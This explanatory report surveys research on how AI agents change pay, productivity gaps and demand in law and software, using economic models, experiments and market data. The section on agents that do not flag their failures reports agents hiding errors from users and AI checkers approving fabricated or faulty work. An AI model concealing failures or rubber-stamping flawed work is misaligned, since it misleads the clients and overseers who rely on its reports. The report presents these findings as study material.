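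Better predictions give people more reason to think about what the outcomes are worth, so prediction and judgement are complements. Agrawal and colleagues say this holds only if judgement is not too difficult. If nobody can work out what the outcomes are worth, a more accurate forecast does not help.

In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) argue that AI narrows the gap in pay when skilled workers stand out because they predict better, since it gives everyone else the same ability. Their example is call-centre staff, whose job is largely to predict which answer will satisfy a customer. They argue that AI widens the gap when skilled workers stand out for their judgement, and expect this most where mistakes have serious consequences.

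A profession can contain both kinds of difference. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal and colleagues work out what happens when people differ both in judgement and in their skill at carrying out the work. With some simplifying assumptions, the value of a person's work is:

V = Γ × (Bs + θ/s)

Here Γ (gamma) is how often the person sees something worth improving, s is skill in carrying out the work, and θ (theta) is the quality of the tool. B depends on how well the person knows which action to take and on how much each improvement is worth. The last term, θ/s, is larger for people with less skill, because the tool supplies the skill they lack.

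If two workers have the same judgement (Γ = 1 and B = 5), but one has a skill of 1 and the other 0.5, their work is worth 5 and 2.5 without the tool. A tool with θ = 1 raises these values to 6 and 4.5, so the gap shrinks from 2.5 to 1.5. If the workers instead have equal skill but different judgement, the tool widens the gap, because the one with the higher Γ has more occasions to use it.

When people differ much more in skill than in judgement, inequality first falls as tools improve and later rises. It rises from the start if people differ only in judgement. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that most early evidence on AI comes from the first stage, when tools mainly replace skill in carrying out the work. The later rise is still a prediction, and it assumes that pay follows the value of a person's work. It also concerns absolute gaps, not ratios.

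The same paper suggests that firms might keep paying for judgement instead of automating the whole job because small shortcomings in judgement add up over a long task. It defines full automation as fixing the system's judgement before the task begins. A person who spots another worthwhile improvement 90% of the time makes nine on average before stopping. A system that is 80% as good at spotting them does so 72% of the time and makes an average of only 2.6.

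That advantage can disappear quickly. A system 95% as good as the person would make 5.9 improvements, and one 99% as good would make 8.2. Agents that revise their plans as they work also fit the assumption of fixed judgement less well than software that follows a checklist.

Junior staff may lose their jobs even where judgement protects their seniors. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a job's pay changes when its most expert task changes, as long as the price of expertise stays the same. Protecting a job's bundle of tasks can then save the senior job but eliminate the less expert job that included the automated work. If a law firm automates document review, a partner would keep the work that determines a partner's pay, but an associate might have little left to do.

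### One shared AI and competitive markets

Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can use the same AI. They argue that firms can rent computing power on demand and will run the best system available. If several systems need similar amounts of computing power, only the best stays in use, although a weaker one can too if it is much cheaper to run.

Experts would earn less if a few companies controlled access to the best agents. Suppose agents can solve half of all problems and would cost 0.5 in a competitive market, but a dominant supplier charges 0.7. The expert who can solve 90% of problems would then earn 2 instead of 4, and the supplier would take the other 2. Agrawal and colleagues warn more generally that a few companies or countries could monopolise access to very capable AI.

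A shortage of computing power would have a similar effect even without a monopoly. When there are too few agents to go round, experts compete for them, and in *The Turing Valley* the whole gain from experts and agents working together then goes to the owners of the machines.

The model also assumes an unlimited supply of problems, each worth the same however many people and agents are working on them. In an extension where computing power exceeds the supply of problems, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people still handle the exceptions. Firms in the model make no profit, but an employer that faces little competition for its experts could keep part of what the formula assigns to them.

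### When agents do not flag their failures

Both of Ide and Talamàs's models assume that agents know when they have failed and pass the problem up. Real agents often keep working after a failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of agent incidents, found that in 38 of 152 cases an interaction could continue over several steps without revealing a failure to the user, and later steps then built on the error. Because the study collected incidents in which something had gone wrong, these figures do not show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

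Having another AI check the work does not necessarily help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identified 44 runs in which a checking step approved faulty work. Of the errors, 16 began as wrong decisions and 16 as fabrications, and the checkers missed evidence that was available to them. Catalini and colleagues add that when a checker has the same weaknesses as the agent, the amount of verified work can look stable while the work gets worse.

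Undetected failures make an expert's span of control look larger than it is. Suppose agents solve half of their problems but flag only half of their failures. The expert receives half as many exceptions as if the agents flagged every failure, and so can take on 20 agents instead of 10. Of their 20 problems, the agents solve 10 and flag 5. An expert who can solve 90% of all problems, including the half the agents solve, solves 4 of those 5. The 5 unflagged failures go to clients as finished work.

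If the expert checks everything instead, the span of control shrinks. When each check takes a fraction k of the expert's time, the formula becomes:

n = 1 / (k + h(1 − z))

With k = 0.1 and h = 0.2, the expert can supervise 5 agents that solve half of their problems, or about 7 that solve 80%. Even if the agents almost never failed, the expert could supervise at most 10, because their work would still need checking.

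What the expert earns then depends on whether clients will buy work that no expert has checked. If they will, agents keep their value of z when working alone, and the expert has to pay that price. If clients refuse, agents without an expert are worth nothing, and plentiful computing power makes them almost free to rent. The formulas give the following pay for the expert who can solve 90% of problems:

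| | Agents that solve 50% | Agents that solve 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flag every failure | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Expert checks everything, but clients also buy unchecked work | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Expert checks everything, and clients refuse unchecked work | 4.5 | 6.4 |

In the middle row, an expert with the better agents would earn more by working alone (0.9). In the bottom row, better agents raise the expert's pay, because the expert approves more good work per check and no longer pays for what the agents could have earned alone. These figures extend the model beyond what Ide and Talamàs tested and assume that clients' demand does not run out. They suggest that a lawyer whose clients insist on a signed opinion is in a stronger position than an engineer whose employer is willing to release unreviewed code.

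A signature protects clients only if the expert has time to check what it covers. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when agents produce decisions much faster than a person can properly verify them, approval becomes a formality and reviewers rely on indirect signs that the work is sound. If checking one agent's work takes a tenth of an expert's time, an expert who signs off the work of 50 agents can properly check at most 10 of them.

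The time each check takes varies with the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that span of control depends on the field, the goal, and how much reliability matters compared with cost. Direct checks of the evidence can save some of an expert's time, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that independent judges and checks on the actual state of the agent's environment could catch most of the failures it examined. An engineer can run a program's tests automatically, and a lawyer can confirm that a cited case exists, but neither check shows whether the program or contract is what the client needs.

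## Do AI tools help the strongest or the weakest performers more?

Most experiments from 2023 to 2025 found that AI assistants helped weaker performers more than strong ones. The evidence on coding agents is mixed. People who understand a problem better get further with an agent, but the least active programmers make the largest percentage gains. The type of tool explains only part of the disagreement between studies, and the task and the way researchers measure performance seem to matter at least as much.

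Hardly any participants in these studies were top professionals. The strong performers were good customer-support workers, consultants, law students and experienced programmers, so the results are only indirect evidence about equity partners and leading AI researchers.

### Assistants that narrowed the gap

In *Generative AI at work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large American company that had introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. On average, workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Novices improved by about a third, while the most experienced workers barely changed. The economists think the system had learned the best workers' habits and spread them to everyone else, so the best workers had little to gain from it.

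Noy and Zhang ran a randomised experiment with 453 professionals who wrote press releases, reports and emails. People with ChatGPT finished about 40% sooner, and graders marked their work 18% higher. Less skilled writers benefited more, as Steele and Cruz (2026) note in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, below-average consultants raised their scores by 43% and above-average consultants by 17%, according to *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an unsigned guide to this research. These percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, so part of the difference could come from consultants who happened to do unusually badly or well on the first test. On one task chosen to be just beyond what GPT-4 could do reliably, consultants with AI were 19 percentage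 points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

Experiments with law students mostly suggest that AI helps the weakest performers more. Choi and Schwarcz gave 48 students exam questions in 2023 and found that GPT-4 helped the weakest students a great deal but lowered the scores of the strongest. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz then tested 59 students on legal drafting. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work changed little. Where quality did improve, the weakest students improved most, while the time saved was about the same for slow and fast students.

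A later trial by Schwarcz and co-authors used six realistic legal tasks to compare Vincent AI, a legal research product, with o1-preview, an OpenAI model designed to reason through problems before answering. Both saved time, by 12% to 37% depending on the task and tool. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* that Vincent AI mainly increased speed, especially for weaker students. The o1-preview model improved quality more. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that these improvements were greatest for students with lower grades and did not come at the expense of students with higher ones.

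One trial shows how much the design of a legal tool can affect the result. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check debt cases in which the defendant had never responded. The AI assistant cited the passage in the court file behind each recommendation, so students could check it quickly. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it, with the largest gains on requirements that called for a long search through documents. The trial mainly compared students with and without AI, rather than weak and strong students.

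The first widely used AI tools for programmers were autocomplete tools, which suggest code as the programmer types. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues combined randomised trials of one such tool at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Among 4,867 developers, those with access to the tool completed 26% more tasks, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. More senior developers gained 8% to 13%, MIT Sloan reports. Part of the difference may come from usage, because newer and lower-ranking developers were more likely to adopt the tool. The researchers had no access to the code, so they could not judge its quality.

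AI can also narrow performance gaps between people with different levels of schooling. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* describes a randomised experiment in which 1,174 adults worked on a general business problem. The more educated group outscored the less educated group by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it, and both groups did better with AI. The problem required no specialist knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence about differences between a good lawyer and an excellent one.

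### Advice that helped the strong and hurt the weak

Otis, Clarke and colleagues found the opposite pattern among small-business owners in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes their five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs, some of whom received an AI adviser built on GPT-4. On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those doing well may have gained more than 15%.

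The difference seems to come from the advice owners chose to follow, not from the questions they asked or the answers they received. Stronger owners more often acted on suggestions specific to their business, while weaker owners more often followed generic ones, according to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the field. For example, a café owner who follows a generic suggestion to cut prices will lose money if customers were happy to pay the old prices.

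Another paper, which people cited as proof that AI favours top experts, is not reliable evidence. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that an AI tool had nearly doubled the output of a company's best materials scientists while doing little for the weakest third. MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or the research.

### Do experienced programmers get more from agents?

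Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of people who used Cursor, a programming tool with autocomplete and an agent. Junior developers were more likely to accept code from autocomplete, and senior developers were more likely to accept it from the agent. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted agent code at a 6% higher rate, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to have the agent plan the work before writing code.

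Developers who accept more agent code do not necessarily gain more from it. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz's summary of the study for Cursor, suggests that experienced developers may give better instructions, be more confident in their ability to check the result, or give the agent more clearly defined tasks. Designers accepted agent code 14% more often than engineers, so the acceptance rate is a doubtful measure of programming skill. Sarkar also found that companies merged 39% more code changes after the agent became Cursor's default. That estimate compares 24 organisations with 8 others and does not show whether junior or senior staff produced the increase.

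Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. It counted a session as a verified success if there was firm evidence that the user achieved the goal, such as code that passed its tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher had them in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% of other users.

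Most of the advantage came from moving beyond novice level, and experts did only slightly better than intermediate users. This is some evidence against the idea that agents greatly benefit the very best. The ratings concern knowledge of the task, so an accountant who knows exactly how a reconciliation should work can count as an expert without ever having written a program. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

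Anthropic's figures show who succeeds with an agent but not who benefits most from having one. Suppose novices working alone would complete 2% of these tasks and experts 25%. The agent would then add 13 percentage points for novices but no more than 8 for experts. The measurement may also be circular, because the model judges both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of a novice, for example, is that Claude corrects the user more often than the reverse, and this may happen more in sessions that go badly.

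In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report a randomised trial with 16 developers. The developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for an average of five years, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. They expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

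METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new participants took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no change. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the most enthusiastic AI users often declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had cut the hourly payment from $150 to $50, which made it harder to recruit people willing to work without their AI agents.

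Some developers also found it hard to report how long a task took, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. The experiment therefore had trouble measuring the effect of this parallel work, which is central to the leverage argument. Neither trial compared these developers with novices, so neither the 2025 slowdown nor the later speed-up shows whether AI helps stronger or weaker programmers more.

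Experience in a profession is also different from experience with agents. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), engineers tried an agent over two days of work at an industrial company. With the agent, they did not complete more tasks, work faster or produce software that worked better, although an earlier study had found that a language model could do key parts of the work. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement partly to the engineers' inexperience with agents. On the second day, the code they wrote with the agent came closer in quality and readability to the code they wrote without it.

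*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants published in November, lists five studies in which junior developers seem to gain more. For senior developers, it cites two studies with smaller gains, one with no significant effect, one in which only experienced developers benefited, and one in which senior developers' productivity fell. Previous experience with AI tools helps more consistently, with effects ranging from neutral to positive.

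Research on legal agents has hardly addressed this question. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that on one test from the vendor Harvey, the best agent fully completed about 7% of matters in May 2026 and 25% in October. On another test, LegalReasonBench, no model completed a whole matter. Both tests score agents working without a lawyer, so they cannot show whether a partner gains more from an agent than a junior associate does.

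### Does the type of tool explain the difference?

*Who the Agent Rewards* attributes the conflicting results to differences in who has to supply the judgement. A chat assistant can give a beginner an answer that experts already know, but an agent needs someone to decide what to build and to notice when the result is wrong, which favours experts. In Ide and Talamàs's model, advice-only AI is likewise better for the least knowledgeable and autonomous agents are better for the most knowledgeable, but the model predicts pay rather than performance.

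Sarkar's contrast between autocomplete and agents fits this explanation, but the Kenyan experiment does not. The entrepreneurs used an assistant that only gave advice, and the gap between stronger and weaker performers still widened.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) offer the closest thing to a direct test in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and measured commits, which are saved bundles of changes. To estimate the effect of each tool, they compared most adopters with similar developers from a year earlier. They also divided developers into quarters by how active they had been before. The extra commits in the table follow from their percentages and starting averages:

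| Tool | Least active quarter: commits per week before | Gain | Extra commits | Most active quarter: commits per week before | Gain | Extra commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 0.9 | 85% | 0.8 | 24.4 | 21% | 5.1 |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |
| Agents that work on their own | 0.3 | 105% | 0.3 | 20.2 | 7% | 1.4 |

With every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents, the least active developers make the largest percentage gains, while the most active add the most commits. The pattern does not reverse between the first row and the last, which is evidence against the view that assistants narrow the gap between weak and strong developers while agents favour the strong.

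AI can narrow the gap between developers in relative terms while widening it in absolute terms, so researchers can reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they use. When developers use agents that work alongside them, the ratio between the most and least active quarters of developers roughly halves, but the difference grows from about 20 commits a week to about 32.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Activity is a poor measure of skill, since an excellent engineer may make fewer public commits than an average one. A rise in commits also doesn't imply an equal rise in finished software, and Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose much less than commits.

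A cap on scores can make AI look more equalising than it is. If graders score writing from 1 to 7, someone who starts at 6 can gain only one point, while someone who starts at 3 can gain four. Time savings have no similar cap, which may be why Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz found that slow and fast students saved similar amounts of time. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Vincent AI saved weaker students more time.

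The task probably matters more than the ceiling or the tool. Customer-support problems often have an answer that a good worker has given before, so a beginner can do well by copying it. Kenyan business owners had to decide whether a plausible suggestion suited their own business. In the consulting experiment, two groups of consultants from the same firm used the same model on different kinds of task, and AI helped one group and misled the other.

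Existing research cannot fully separate these influences. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which pools studies of programming, found no significant difference by tool interface or participants' experience, but it includes too few studies to rule one out. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, found no study that compares different generations of AI model while holding developers' experience and task difficulty constant.

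### Which occupations give work to agents?

Experts can gain from AI agents only if they use them. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for signs of delegation in about 888,000 "skill" files on GitHub, each containing instructions for an agent to do a particular job. They measured how closely the files' descriptions resembled nearly 18,000 work tasks in O*NET, a US government database, and used the results to score 748 occupations. Scores range from 0.04 for oral surgeons to 0.19 for computer programmers.

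Among occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, such as software developer, doubling the typical wage goes with a score about 0.025 higher. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, doubling the wage goes with a score about 0.013 lower. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate collection of about 53,000 skills from the company Manus.

They suggest two possible reasons. The work of highly educated, highly paid people may depend on judgement and personal contact, which are hard to write down as instructions. Or these professionals may be able to write down their methods but choose not to, because they would lose control over their work. If the first reason is right, adoption should rise as agents improve.

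American lawyers need a professional degree, so they belong to the group in which adoption falls as pay rises. This is still weak evidence about law, because several of the occupations with the lowest adoption scores are well-paid medical ones, such as dermatologists and oral surgeons, whose hands-on work has little in common with drafting a contract. The decline remains after the researchers adjust for how much of each occupation's work AI tools could speed up, but the adjustment may not fully capture this difference.

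The files also come mostly from technically skilled early adopters, and a programmer can publish a skill for reviewing contracts without having practised law. Law firms have good reason to keep their instructions private. Lee and colleagues compare whole occupations, so their results do not show whether a senior partner delegates more to agents than a junior associate in the same firm does.

### Why pay may not follow performance

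When AI narrows the difference between two people's work, their employer may not change their pay. At a large American law firm with a fixed salary scale, for example, if a weak third-year associate catches up with a strong one, neither associate's salary changes.

Pay can also stay unequal because a small remaining difference is still worth a lot of money. Suppose one lawyer catches a serious flaw in a contract 95% of the time and another catches it 80%. With AI, their rates rise to 98% and 92%, so the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 6. If the flaw would cost the client $100 million, choosing the weaker lawyer still adds $6 million to the expected loss. The client can afford to pay a large premium for the better lawyer, though less than before on a deal of the same size.

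Employers may respond to more productive juniors by hiring fewer of them. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that junior hiring fell by about 8% relative to experienced hiring for each one-unit increase in its measure of a role's coding intensity. Performance experiments cannot detect such a change in hiring because they measure only their participants. If lower-paid jobs disappeared, a team's average pay could rise even if nobody who stayed got a raise.

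A narrower performance gap can also lower the pay of strong performers. Steele and Cruz describe research by Autor and Thompson, who found that automating an occupation's expert tasks opens it to more workers but reduces wages, while automating its less expert tasks raises wages but leaves it open to fewer workers. If an assistant lets an average lawyer draft as well as a good one, the good lawyer has to compete with many more people for drafting work, and both lawyers may charge less for it.

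## If every expert produces more, does pay rise or do prices fall?

When AI makes a whole profession more productive, the price of its work tends to fall, and average pay rises only if clients buy a lot more. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. The evidence for both professions is poor, but it suggests that demand for software responds strongly to price and demand for legal services less so.

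### From output to earnings

Imagine a profession with a fixed number of experts whose work clients treat as interchangeable. If the elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), is the same at every price, clients buy a quantity

Q = A × P^(−ε)

where P is the price and A reflects the size of the market. Suppose AI agents raise the average expert's output by a factor g. The profession then has g times as much work to sell, and the price has to fall until clients want all of it:

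(new price ÷ old price)^(−ε) = g, so new price ÷ old price = g^(−1/ε)

An expert whose own output rises by a factor k sells k times as much at the new price, and so earns

k × g^(−1/ε)

times as much as before. The table shows the result when average output doubles (g = 2), before anyone pays for the agents:

| Elasticity of demand | New price | Earnings if own output stays the same (k = 1) | Earnings if it doubles (k = 2) | Earnings if it triples (k = 3) |
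|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% of the old price | 0.25 times | 0.5 times | 0.75 times |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 times | Unchanged | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 71% | 0.7 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, an expert who triples their output earns a quarter less than before, and would have to quadruple it to earn the same. The elasticity affects everyone's pay in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ratio between experts' pay. An expert can therefore gain a large pay lead over their colleagues and still earn less than before.

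New entrants push the price down further. If the number of experts grows by a factor m and average output per expert by a factor g, the price is multiplied by (m × g)^(−1/ε), where ε is the elasticity of demand. With a quarter more experts and average output doubled, someone who triples their output earns 0.48 times as much as before at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.2 times at 1 and 1.9 times at 2. Low pay pushes the price back up, because some experts leave and others never join.

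Experts do better if clients see other people's work as a poor substitute for theirs. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and the general price halves, but one expert's price falls only to 80% of its old level. If that expert still triples their output, they earn 2.4 times as much as before instead of 1.5 times. But they have to find the extra clients, which can be hard in a narrow specialism. A lawyer who already handles 20 of the 25 mergers of some rare kind each year can add only a quarter to their earnings unless they raise their fees or move into other work.

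### How much more legal work would clients buy?

The most direct figure for law comes from *Estimated Price Elasticities of Demand for Various Goods and Services*, a table drawn from a 1990s economics textbook. It lists the short-run price elasticity of demand for legal services as 0.4. The underlying studies date from 1966 to 1988, and the table doesn't show which study each figure came from. One of the studies covers consumer spending, so the 0.4 may describe households rather than the companies that hire large law firms.

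Taken literally, an elasticity of 0.4 means that doubling lawyers' total output would cut prices by 82%, and even a lawyer who tripled their own output would earn about half as much as before. Prices would probably not fall that far, because many lawyers would turn down work or leave the profession first. Buyers also respond more when they have time to adjust. In the same table, the elasticity for airline travel is 0.1 in the short run and 2.4 in the long run.

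The legal profession's past growth is a poor guide to how clients respond to lower prices. *Legislation, Regulation and Litigation* (Reshef and Slattery, 2026) describes a shift in demand for American lawyers between 1970 and 1990, meaning that clients wanted more work at any given price. The profession can grow through such a shift without any price cut.

People who expect AI to create more legal work often point to unmet need. Chang (2026), in *AI Legal Labor and the Jevons Paradox*, starts from William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Chang argues that cheaper services will bring in clients who could not afford a lawyer before, and notes that low-income Americans get inadequate or no legal help with 92% of their civil legal problems. Terms.Law's *AI & The Future Demand for Legal Services* attributes the 92% figure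 to the Legal Services Corporation but omits "low-income", which makes the untapped market look much larger.

Jevons's paradox requires a price elasticity of demand (ε) above 1. If a task takes half as many hours and costs half as much, clients buy 2^ε times as many tasks, so total hours change by a factor of 2^ε ÷ 2. Hours fall by about a third at an elasticity of 0.4 and double at an elasticity of 2. We can't tell from unmet need which elasticity is closer to the truth, because a tenant facing eviction may be unable to pay even a tenth of today's fee. Few such clients would hire the large commercial firms where the best-paid partners work.

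Some people may use AI instead of a lawyer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* found that self-representation in American federal civil cases has risen sharply since 2022, especially in several types of case that need a lot of drafting. Yet households' inflation-adjusted spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, and demand did not systematically fall faster in the specialties where AI performs best. These trends are reassuring for lawyers, but estimating how demand responds to price would require a fall in fees to compare them with.

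The response is also likely to differ by field. *AI and the law* (2024), a theoretical paper, argues that AI encourages lawsuits by making it cheaper to go to court, but also helps people write more complete contracts, which leave less to dispute. These effects work in opposite directions in contract and property law. In tort law, which covers injuries and similar harms, there is usually no contract to improve, so cheaper litigation should lead to more lawsuits.

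In litigation, one side's work also creates work for the other. When American litigants began exchanging digital documents before trial, they used the extra material to burden their opponents rather than to save money, according to Lawfare, which covers law and security. If AI has the same effect, litigators could stay busy even though their clients gain little.

### Has cheaper software created more demand?

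The evidence for software is better, though still indirect. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) compares the growth of American software output, adjusted for price changes, with the number of developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, by about 9.3% a year, so employers needed more developers. They have added over 400,000 since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

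These growth rates would imply an elasticity of about 2.4 at the earlier rate of productivity growth and 1.6 at the later one, if prices fell as fast as productivity rose and nothing else increased demand. Bessen makes no such estimate, and the true figure is probably lower because smartphones and a growing economy also increased demand for software. The period since 2022 is short, and jobs can increase without pay rising.

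Demand can also level off. In Bessen's example of textiles, machines made cloth so much cheaper that employment grew for over a century, until people had enough cloth that lower prices no longer increased sales much. Better data would help show whether software is approaching that point. The University of Chicago economist Alex Imas wants a "Manhattan Project" to gather economic data faster, The Argument reports.

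### More code, but how much more software?

The formula includes only work that clients buy. Two studies from 2026 show that AI can increase the amount of code much faster than the amount of finished software or the number of users.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

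He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that developers' own use of AI raised their output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at once, and AI may or may not have caused it.

The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output, while light users' output did not rise. These figures resemble the example with k = 3 and g = 2, but companies do not buy their engineers' pull requests at a market price. Also, the most productive developers may simply have had more reason to use AI.

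Human review did not keep up with the code being written. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on a survey and interviews, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulties of a higher volume of pull requests.

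The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the number of reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold, and reversal figures miss problems that develop slowly, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The study did not measure how much value the extra changes added.

In Demirer and colleagues' data on GitHub developers, autocomplete and both kinds of agent together raised commits by 180% and the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%. Releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for users, rose by only 30%. The 30% figure excludes agents that work on their own, because they cannot publish a release.

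The economists explain the gap with a model in which software passes through stages, from lines of code to a release, and each stage requires human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, so neither can easily replace the other. (This differs from the elasticity of demand.) In their formula, if human effort stays the same, doubling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by 43% and of the one after that by 25%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

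Agents have already overcome that limit at the early stages. Developers who used agents that work alongside them changed 187% more files, because the agents assembled code as well as writing it. If agents also take over testing and release, more of the extra code could reach users.

The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the apps are worse or users have trouble finding them. If revenue is proportional to usage, twice as many apps with the same total audience earn half as much each on average, and a developer who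 doubles their number of apps earns no more than before.

The study leaves out software that companies buy or build for their own use, for which there may be plenty of unmet demand. Bessen's output figures cover more of the industry, but they end in 2025.

Bottlenecks limit both how much more an expert can sell and how far the price falls. Suppose every expert writes 2.8 times as much but can sell only 1.3 times as much. At an elasticity of 0.5, average earnings fall by 23%, compared with 64% if clients could buy everything the experts wrote. At an elasticity of 2, average earnings rise by 14% instead of 67%. A bottleneck therefore reduces experts' losses when demand responds little to price, and reduces their gains when it responds a lot. People who can clear the bottleneck, such as engineers trusted to approve risky changes, have a further advantage because their time becomes scarcer.

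### Who keeps the extra revenue?

Clients get part of the gain through lower prices. The expert, the employer and the AI vendor then divide any increase in revenue. Suppose an expert brings in $400,000 a year and receives $300,000. If the expert's output triples while average output doubles, and the elasticity is 1, the price halves and the expert's revenue rises to $600,000. If agents cost $10,000 a year, the expert and employer have $190,000 of the increase left to share.

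How much of this gain the expert gets depends on outside offers. A rival that could earn as much from the expert could offer up to $490,000 and still keep the $100,000 that the employer kept before. If half of the gain depends on the employer's own code, data or reputation, the rival can offer no more than $395,000, and the employer has to match only that.

A law partner with loyal clients can also threaten to take their business to another firm, which few salaried engineers can do.

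Clients can do more legal work in-house, and many already ask law firms to share their savings from AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, companies spent less on outside lawyers and relied more on their own, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Law firms reduced staff and changed how they set prices, and more than a decade later legal fees were still rising more slowly than before the crisis. A fall in demand caused that change, but AI could have a similar effect if it helps companies do more legal work themselves. There was little sign of a move to in-house work by 2024. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* reports that 29.0% of privately employed American lawyers worked outside the legal-services industry that year, compared with 28.7% in 2019.

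The vendor's share is still fairly small but has grown quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $10,000 a year. Each extra pull request cost about $37 if AI caused the whole increase in pull requests, or about $61 on the researchers' more cautious estimate. Neither figure includes time spent reviewing the code. Developers were using the tool far more, so the rise in spending doesn't necessarily mean that the vendor raised its prices.

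An AI vendor with a monopoly could charge more, but this would not hurt every worker. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model an economy in which, as AI improves, pay rises faster than total output for people who help build it and falls for people it can replace, such as routine coders and legal clerks. Pay for people in neither group, such as managers and doctors, grows in line with total output, partly because the model gives them a fixed share of it. A monopolist's higher prices slow the adoption of AI, so AI builders gain less and people in replaceable jobs lose less.

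Experts might keep more of the gain by working in small firms. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) argues that in fast-changing fields such as law and software, small firms that use AI could pay more than large ones. Each employee would bring in more revenue, and losing one key engineer would do far more damage to a firm of 10 people than to one of 10,000. The prediction depends on the firm keeping the surplus from AI rather than losing it to platforms or AI vendors.

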